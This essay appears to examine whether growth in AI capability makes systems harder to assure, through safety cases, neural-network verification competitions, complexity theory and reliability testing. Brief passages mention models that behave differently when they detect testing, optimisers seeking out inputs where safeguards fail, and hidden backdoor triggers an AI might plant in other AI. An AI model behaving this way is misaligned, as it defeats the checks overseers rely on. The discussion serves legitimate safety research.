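# Does growth in capability make learned systems steadily harder to assure?

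## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Assurance means producing evidence and arguments that justify a stated degree of confidence in a claim about a system. Engineers practise it wherever a failure could kill people or cost a great deal of money, as in aviation, railways, nuclear power and medical devices. Regulators and developers now also want it for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A common worry is that each gain in what a learned system can do makes it harder to show that the system is safe or reliable. This plausible worry combines several claims that need different evidence, and some of them could be true while others are false.

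### Assurance, testing and proof

The basic vocabulary is fairly settled. The glossary entry *security assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. ISO's international vocabulary standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that joins the two. When the claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, engineers call the documented claim, evidence and argument a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the practice is now moving from aircraft and reactors to AI.

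For a passenger lift, the claim might be that the car never moves while a door is open. The argument is that every door has a switch, the controller cuts power to the motor whenever any switch reads "open", and the brake clamps on when the motor loses power. The evidence would include the wiring diagram, the failure records for that type of switch, and the results of trials on the installed lift. An inspector who doubts the claim could ask whether the switches fail more often in damp buildings, or whether the trials covered a power cut between floors.

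Evidence about software comes mostly from testing and formal verification. Testing means running the system on chosen cases and observing what it does. An engineer might send the lift on a thousand trips, forcing the doors at odd moments, and find no unwanted movement. This is useful evidence, but if none of the trips combined an overload, a fire alarm and a sticking door, it does not show what happens when all three coincide. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification for every input in a stated range. The engineer writes the controller's rules as a mathematical model and the requirement as a formula ("if the motor is on, all doors are closed"), then has a program check every state the controller can reach.

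The proof covers far more than the trips do, but it takes more work. With ten on/off signals the controller has at most 1,024 combinations to check; with twenty it has over a million, and with thirty over a billion. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, an account of a career in both, Donaldson (2026) counts this state explosion among the main reasons formal verification has had so little practical effect. Handwritten proofs avoid the explosion but are long. The seL4 kernel, the core program of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of C, and its proofs and supporting material come to about 200,000 lines, or about 23 per line of code. Randomised testing finds real bugs in projects of millions of lines, though it cannot show that none remain.

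A proof is also only as good as its specification. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case from a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after it had opened a valve to let in more catalyst. The plant's engineers had meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken the requirement to mean the valve settings, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. The software did what its programmers had specified, and a proof against their specification would have succeeded.

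### Why learned systems are awkward at any size

People can read the lift controller's rules because a person wrote them. The developers of a learned system instead choose a design, a body of data and an objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text. Training then adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system does well on the objective. Even a small network that reads handwritten digits has no written rule for recognising a 7. There is also no precise specification to prove the network correct against, because nobody can say exactly which ink marks should count as a 7.

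Lee and colleagues describe three problems this creates for a safety case. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of designing them in. Evaluators often have no fixed right answer to check against, so they rely on comparison with an existing system or on expert opinion, which supports a weaker conclusion such as "no worse than before". And a company that builds on someone else's model may find that the supplier has changed it, which violates the usual assumption that the approved configuration stays the same. Shaw adds that machine learning is statistical, so assurances about its results can only be probabilistic.

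A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes its next piece of text as a well-defined function of its weights and the preceding text. This function is the one clean specification available. Donaldson and collaborators are trying to prove that the software that serves such models to users computes exactly that function. A proof would rule out a class of software faults, but it would not show whether the function's output includes dangerous advice, which is usually what people want to know.

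All of this is true of networks of every size. It explains why learned systems are hard to assure to begin with, but on its own it is no reason to expect them to become harder to assure as they improve.

### Three different claims

Capability here means how well and how widely a system performs tasks, on some named measure. Assurance effort means the labour, computation, data and time needed to support one claim about a system at one level of confidence. The weakest version of the idea that assurance gets harder with capability is that a much more capable system takes more effort to assure than a weak one. A more demanding version is that the effort rises with every increase in capability, which is what "steadily" has to mean. A third version is that the effort grows faster than capability does.

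Some of these can be true while others are false. Suppose that three successively stronger models cost $1,000, $10,000 and $8,000 to assure (the figures are invented). Assurance has become harder from the first model to the last, but not from the second to the third. If the cost instead rose by a tenth each time capability doubled, it would rise at every step but much more slowly than capability.

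The phrase "at one level of confidence" also matters, because assurance costs more when more confidence is required. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, loosely estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at its lowest assurance level, around $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the top two. A comparison between a weak model and a strong one therefore has to hold the level of confidence constant.

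Published arguments for the pessimistic view often concern a slightly different claim. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the economy as a race between the cost of automating a task, which falls exponentially with computing power and accumulated knowledge, and the cost of verifying the result, which stays high because verification takes human time. They conclude that the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check is widening. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes a related argument about research, that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers at little extra cost, but checking them does not get easier at the same rate.

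Both arguments could be right even if no single check takes more work. If a referee needs a day per paper and the number of papers grows tenfold, total refereeing time grows tenfold while each paper still takes a day. That is a serious problem for journals, but it is not evidence that a stronger system is harder to assure. Besides, the model of Catalini and colleagues is theoretical, and it assumes that verification costs fall slowly.

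### Elasticity, and the trouble with it

The claim about rates needs a number. Economists compare growth rates by elasticity, the change in the logarithm of one quantity divided by the change in the logarithm of another. Write C₁ and C₂ for the cost of assuring a weaker and a stronger system, and K₁ and K₂ for their capabilities. Then

elasticity = (log C₂ − log C₁) ÷ (log K₂ − log K₁).

Suppose a claim about one model costs $100,000 to support, and the same claim about a model with twice the capability costs $800,000. Cost has doubled three times while capability has doubled once, so the elasticity is 3. An elasticity above 1 means that cost grows faster than capability, one between 0 and 1 means that cost grows more slowly, and a negative one means that the more capable system is cheaper to assure.

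The simpler measure, cost divided by capability, is misleading. As microkerneldude's blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) explains, comparing such ratios makes sense only where the two quantities can be expected to grow in proportion, and in formal proof they do not. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results in a proof) from seL4 and two other large developments, some 215,000 lines in all. They found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement to be proved, so doubling the statement makes the proof four times as long, an elasticity of 2. Their earlier work had indicated that human effort rises in proportion to proof length, so the elasticity of effort should also be about 2. This is the right general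 kind of measurement, but it concerns ordinary software and relates proof length to the length of a statement, which is very different from the capability of a model.

Capability is the hardest quantity to measure here because it has no agreed unit. Suppose the model in the invented example doubled its score on one test and multiplied it by sixteen, or four doublings, on another. The bill doubled three times, so the elasticity is 3 against the first test and 0.75 against the second. The choice of test therefore reverses the verdict on the claim about rates, even though the models and the bill are the same.

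The leading developers disagree about what to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick; Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers usually report its logarithm, the loss, and a lower loss is better. A reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that the loss after the first stage of training takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as they appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, set that loss beside Anthropic's own index of capability:

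| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so an elasticity based on it would require division by zero. The two measures rank o3 and GPT-4.5 in opposite orders. If GPT-4.5 were harder to assure than o3, that would count for the claim on one measure and against it on the other, so the choice of measure can affect whether the evidence supports even the modest claim that assurance gets harder at all.

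The index is also a problem, because elasticity needs a scale with a true zero and a composite index has no natural one. The score rises by 12% from GPT-4o to o1. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the gaps between models unchanged but turn that rise into 57%. For an eightfold rise in cost, the elasticity would drop from about 18 to under 5.

Comparison across companies is even worse, because each developer computes its loss on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes. The scale is also compressed. According to the same article, OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to resolve open problems in mathematics, a drop of less than a quarter for what most people would call an enormous gain in capability.

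The relation between the measures also changes over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, scores on a public capability index still rise 52% as fast as the frontier trend when perplexity is held fixed (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the largest companies' closed models. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that progress accelerated in 2024 by 90% on the index and 40% on the time horizon. The time horizon, devised by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. It has a unit and a zero, but METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*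 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

An elasticity therefore means little unless the measure of capability is specified. The direction of change depends less on the measure than the size does. If every reasonable measure ranks two systems in the same order, then whether cost rises or falls from the less capable system to the more capable one is the same on all of them.

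### What could push the cost up or down

Assurance could take more work because the system to be analysed is larger. The lift controller has this problem, since every added signal doubles its number of states. Similarly, a bigger network has more parts to deal with for anyone trying to prove something about it or explain its internal workings.

Assurance could become harder because failures become rarer. An afternoon of testing can reveal the faults of a system that fails once in ten uses, but a system that fails once in a million will probably pass a hundred thousand trials without failing. How much this matters depends on the requirement. A fixed standard, such as at most one failure per million uses, stays the same as systems improve. A tightening standard, such as estimating the error rate to within half its value, becomes stricter as they improve. The same improvement in a model can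 therefore make a fixed standard easier to meet and a tightening standard harder.

A wider range of uses and higher stakes would also add to the work of assurance. Shaw observes that successful products take on new duties, and the confidence they need should rise as people delegate more to them and as the consequences of failure grow. A developer can sometimes argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do the harm in question, but can't use that argument once the model becomes capable of it. However, part of the added work comes from requiring more claims, or more confidence in each, and a fair comparison has to count that part separately.

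The last source of difficulty is that a sufficiently capable model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas the lift runs the same way whether or not an inspector is in it. The test results then show how the model behaves under test conditions, and extending them to ordinary use takes further evidence.

Other forces could make assurance easier. Stronger systems may behave more regularly. A poor translation model can translate a sentence well but garble it when someone adds a comma, so a tester learns little from one success. If a better model treats both versions alike, one test stands in for many. Computation also gets cheaper, so each trial costs less. This helps less with exhaustive proof, because where each added signal doubles the number of states, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more signal in the same time.

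AI can also do some of the checking. Donaldson finds that language models have become very good at writing formal proofs, and nobody has to trust the models, because a conventional program checks each step and rejects a bad proof. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects automation to lower the price of audits, though rising stakes may justify enough extra checking to cancel the saving. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, since the two may share blind spots. That objection does not apply to the proof checker Donaldson describes, which is an ordinary program and not a model, but the checker covers only what someone has correctly stated as a theorem.

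## Proving properties of neural networks, from aircraft collision avoidance to the 2026 verification competition

Some learned systems have requirements that an engineer can write down exactly. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table of advice for each situation, but the table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. They therefore trained 45 small neural networks to replace it, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter (the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

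Testers had run the collision avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. To cover every input in a range, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote a program that either proves a property or finds an input that violates it. On 41 of the 45 networks, they proved that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" always stays below a set threshold; the program ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds in total, an average of about 2 hours 40 minutes each. Two properties about an intruder directly ahead took between five and eleven minutes per network. One property of a single network took 50 hours and another never finished, while the simplest queries took seconds.

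This was slow, but it was a large advance. Each network has 300 units in its hidden layers (those between input and output), while earlier tools built for the purpose could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Each unit in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) to the total. ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If a unit's total always has the same sign, its output is a linear function of its inputs, which is easy to reason about. Units whose total could be positive or negative are harder to analyze.

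Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units, and the output

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The check that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which works forward through the network and tracks the range of values each unit can take. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so the bound on their sum is [0, 2]. Because 2 is greater than 1.5, the check is inconclusive, even though the network meets the requirement because f(x) is the absolute value of x and its true range is [0, 1]. The bound is loose because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

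Case splitting solves the problem. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the total is x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.5.

One split settled both units here because both depend on the sign of x. In a larger network, the units can switch separately, and each undecided unit can double the number of cases, as each added signal did for the lift controller. A network with n undecided units can therefore have 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ if all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network are undecided.

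Katz and colleagues stayed far below that number. Fixing one unit narrows the ranges of later units, which often fixes those as well, and they found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The 41 proofs described above needed about 37,000 splits per network.

Better bounds reduce the splitting further. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x. Linear bounds of this kind preserve the dependence of both units on the same x, so they prove the requirement without any splitting.

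The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. Each unit in the first hidden layer divides the input space in two along a flat boundary, and each resulting region corresponds to one combination of "on" and "off" units. With few inputs, the number of regions is limited. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the bound for m units on d inputs as a multiple of mᵈ. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 units on five inputs, which allows at most about 2.4 million combinations, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) ways to set 50 units on or off. An image classifier with thousands of inputs gets no such reduction.

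### The 2026 competition

Developers of verification programs have competed every year since 2020 on the same problems and equally priced hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen programs. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A verifier that its developers wrote with an AI coding tool came second with 3,108.

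The ACAS Xu networks are still among the problems, now with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three programs solved all 186. The first 45 entries in the results appear to be the "distant and much slower" property, one for each network, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on each. In 2017 the average was 2 hours 40 minutes, with four failures. Better algorithms and faster hardware have cut the time by a factor of several thousand for the same networks and the same claim. A system can therefore become much easier to assure without changing.

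The range of problems is also growing. Entrants vote on which sets of problems belong in the main track, and the number rose from 16 in 2025 to 24 in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest.

Success does not simply decline with size, as a few of the 2026 results show:

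| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The competition's winner solved every problem on VGG16, the largest network, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The choice of problems explains some of this gap. The properties for VGG16 start with changes to a single pixel, whereas the transformer set's designers threw out every image that a quick bound could settle. The networks' design also contributes, because a transformer multiplies computed quantities together and contains functions other than ReLU, and straight lines fit both less well. The designers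 had to cut the transformers to two or three layers to make the problem feasible, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, which is hard to believe. Judges catch a false "proved" only when somebody produces a counterexample, and the designers of this set had removed most of the images for which they could find one.

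The image problems are also narrow. The task in each is to determine whether any change within a small limit can alter the label of a single picture. A proof for one photograph of a dog covers slightly altered copies of that photograph but not other pictures of dogs.

Most of these proofs also treat numbers as exact, while real hardware rounds them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested programs that verify the code itself, rounding included, and found that networks of 64 to 512 units were at the limit of what these programs could handle. Proving a stricter claim about the same network can therefore take far more computation.

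### From image classifiers to language models

The largest language models have around a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 14 million times as many as the competition's transformers. Nobody has verified a network of that size. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, and even there they had to treat each layer separately. Their verifier can carry a set of possible inputs through a layer, but the bounds loosen at each step and soon become too wide to be useful.

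*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covered all of GPT-2 and tested whether tiny changes to the numbers that represent a text could alter the predicted next word. At one size of change, the method certified 54% of the samples. Sampling then revealed cases where the bounds were wrong, so the researchers widened the safety margin until the errors disappeared, which reduced the certified share to 40%. A margin chosen this way provides useful evidence but not a proof.

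Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because their inputs are hard to describe. The competition's image problems confine the input to a small box around one picture, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Texts can't be bounded this way. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and look at the output would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A proof becomes possible only if somebody can describe the inputs of interest compactly, for example as every sentence that fits a certain grammar.

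### Wider networks and certified training

The evidence so far does not compare a weaker system with a stronger one on the same claim. The best comparison in the competition report comes from six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen used certified training, which adds a penalty based on the worst output that bound propagation cannot rule out, and so favours networks for which quickly computed bounds are tight.

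The classifiers come in pairs with the same layout, but one in each pair is wider, with more units per layer. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images to prove that no permitted change could alter the label. A limit of 2/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 2. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

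| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

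In the first pair, the wide network is more accurate but harder to verify, with lower certified accuracy and more than twice as many timeouts. Its undecided images alone took 16.6 days of computing, compared with 7.6 days for the standard network.

The wide network could still be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy, because the verifier timed out on some images before determining whether they were safe. If all of those images were safe, certified accuracy would rise to 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one.

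The other pairs make it hard to generalize. On TinyImageNet, timeouts also rose, by 70%, but certified accuracy went up slightly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the number of timeouts was nearly the same, with 134 images for the standard network and 132 for the wide one. A plausible reason is that training against larger changes pushes more units firmly to one side of zero, so extra width adds few undecided units, but the competition report includes no test of this.

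The elasticity from the previous section gives odd results here. If capability is one divided by the error rate, the elasticity of timeouts is about 7 for the first pair and about 46 for TinyImageNet. The second figure is so large only because the wider network was barely more accurate. Timeouts seem to follow a network's width and training method more closely than its capability.

Another problem set also shows that verification can become harder without any change in capability. It uses a tool called ReluSplitter, which rearranges a network's units to produce a second network that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify because more of its units are undecided.

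### What the complexity results imply

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the question is whether some input makes the network break the requirement, and the evidence is the input itself, since anyone can run the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

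One way to show that verification is hard is to turn logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause on a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds. Each puzzle can be turned into a ReLU network whose output reaches a certain value only if its input encodes a solution. Anyone who could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

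Therefore, no method is fast on every network unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most researchers doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has proved it either way. Even if they are right, some networks, perhaps including typical trained ones, could be quick to verify, and the worst-case running time might not be exponential. The competition includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. A 100-variable puzzle has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but α,β-CROWN solved all 100 networks within the time limits.

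NP-completeness also provides little information about how growth in capability affects verification, because tiny and enormous networks belong to the same complexity class. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* notes that the equivalent hardness result for proving a network safe applies to networks with only two layers.

More precise predictions about running time relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) defines it as the claim that no method can solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time in the number of variables. Under that assumption, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) showed that for one basic verification problem the exponent in the running time must grow roughly with the square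 of the number of layers plus the number of inputs. This looked like a general rule that larger networks take longer to verify.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow's article *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The bound on verification could still be true, but the argument for it no longer holds. NP-completeness is unaffected because it never depended on the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open. The refutation also does not provide a faster verifier. Applying the new method to a network would require translating the network's arithmetic into logical variables, and there could be enough of them to cancel the gain.

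*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives some evidence that networks can be hard to verify without perfectly tuned weights. When an adversary chooses a network's weights and a little random noise then shifts every one of them, the hard cases remain. This weakens the objection that verification is hard only in the worst case, though training on data is very different from adding noise to an adversary's network.

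### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the most direct attempt to turn these results into a claim about capability. Yao argues that the computation needed to prove an AI system safe grows exponentially as the system becomes more capable. The paper measures a system's expressiveness by a number m, roughly the number of yes-or-no inputs on which the system can represent any function, and assumes that m rises with capability. A sufficiently expressive system could encode any logical formula so that its behaviour is safe only if the formula is always true. Checking whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete. The trap in the title is that the need for proof grows along with its difficulty, because a more capable system can do more damage and society therefore tolerates fewer errors.

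The argument moves from what a system could represent to what it does represent. A larger network can encode harder formulas, but the theorem doesn't show that training will produce a network that does.

Yao's hardness result covers error tolerances smaller than the system's lowest possible nonzero error rate, which is something like 2⁻ᵐ. That is about one in a billion for m = 30 and one in 10³⁰ for m = 100, so the threshold falls as systems become more expressive. A requirement of one failure in a billion therefore leaves the intractable region once m is large enough, although Yao says it falls squarely within that region for any sufficiently complex system. A standard would have to tighten exponentially with m to stay in the region, and Yao's theorem about society's shrinking tolerance shows that the tolerance tends to zero but not how fast.

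Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results rarely matter in practice, and replies that a capable system is an optimiser, which will seek out the rare inputs where its safeguards fail, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to want a guarantee that covers the worst input, but the complexity theorem is about the worst network a verifier could be given. The ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in their range and now take about two seconds.

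A network can be designed to defeat the verifier. Yao describes a system with a hidden trigger protected by cryptography, so that finding the trigger is as hard as breaking the cryptography. Verifying such a network would be hopeless, however good verifiers became on ordinary ones. This is a serious worry with a malicious developer, or with an AI that builds other AI and has something to hide. But the difficulty depends on the designer's intent, and a weak model can carry such a trigger as well as a strong one.

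The opposing view is that developers can choose networks that are easy to verify. Kuper, Katz and colleagues recommended this in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018). They found that many narrow layers were generally easier to handle than a few wide ones, and that it helped to split one large network into a family of small ones, as the ACAS Xu developers had already done for hardware reasons. Certified training, which trains a network with verification in mind, takes the idea further and also works on parts of language models. Ladner and Althoff trained a simpler network to stand in for the contents of one GPT-2 layer, and certified training cut the proved limit on its error by about 90%.

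*Verified SHAP* (2026) addresses a related task, proving how much each input contributed to a network's output. On one small dataset, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, and the complexity of the boundary between the network's different answers mattered more. This supports the reply, since a bigger network need not have a more complicated boundary. But Yao could still be right, since a network that can do many more things presumably does have one.

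Training a network to be verifiable can also make it less accurate. In the certified-training table, the standard network's accuracy falls from 83.5% to 57.2% when the developer trains it to withstand changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* predicts a similar problem for language models, because a general cap on how sharply the output can respond to the input would prevent the abrupt shifts of attention that a model needs to follow an algorithm. Developers can therefore avoid worst-case hardness by training networks to be verifiable, but so far those networks have been less capable than the ones people want to use. This is some evidence that more capable networks are harder to verify, but it reflects today's training methods, and better methods could weaken it.

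### Nobody has a formula for "harmless"

Even if a verifier were fast enough for a trillion parameters, someone would still have to specify what it should prove, which can be difficult even for aircraft. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" was never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. This property failed on 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they can give "clear of conflict" a bad score when the previous advice was to turn. The researchers later learned that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the property they had specified, not in the networks.

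The gap is much wider for language. The competition's safeNLP problems come from two collections of sentences, one containing questions about whether the speaker is talking to a robot and the other containing medical questions. The designers took each relevant sentence, generated paraphrases, converted them all into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. The task is to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

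Even a successful proof here covers only a box of numbers, which stands in for "everything that means the same as this sentence" because nobody knows how to define that set precisely. Some points in the box correspond to no sentence, and a new wording of the same medical question could fall outside it.

Yao turns this difficulty into an "enumeration paradox". Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but making the result safe would require that same list, so safety through machine learning is logically impossible. This conclusion is too strong, because a partial specification can rule out particular disasters without describing everything that good behaviour involves. The developers of the ACAS Xu networks used learning to save memory, and engineers could still state and prove useful properties of the networks.

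Still, partial specifications cover a smaller share of what matters as a system takes on more kinds of work. A collision avoidance network has five inputs and five possible outputs, and a page of formulas captures most of what could go wrong. A language model that writes software, answers medical questions and negotiates contracts can do harm in ways that depend on who is asking and what they do next. A faster verifier would not help with that, because nobody has a formula that defines "harmless."

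## Driverless cars and the number of tests that show a failure is rare

Nobody has a formula for safe driving either, but people can recognise a fatal crash. Engineers who can recognise failure can run a system many times and count the failures, even if they can't define success. How much testing they need depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same probability p of killing someone in every mile it drives, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − p, so the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small.

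A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs a test that a car with rate p would pass no more than 5% of the time. If passing means having no deaths at all, then

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million uses without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Requiring 99% confidence raises the distance to about 420 million miles, while 50%, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, lowers it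 to 64 million. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the car's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

A test can still show that deaths are rare if one occurs, provided it was planned from the start to tolerate one death. Such a test takes about 4.7/p miles instead of 3/p, or 435 million miles at the death rate of human drivers.

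### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

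In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies tested at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure. They considered ten copies a realistic maximum because such systems are expensive.

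Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only one half. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure. An observer with strong earlier evidence could need less testing, but someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million hours without failure must have almost believed the program could achieve that before testing it.

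One proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could rely on the failures being independent. If the versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the failures were independent. In an earlier experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts.

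The argument has an exception, important for AI, when a system can be tested much faster than it is used. A system that receives one input a day in service, but takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement. Cars have to cover their miles in real time, while a developer can question thousands of copies of a language model at once. But someone still has to judge whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

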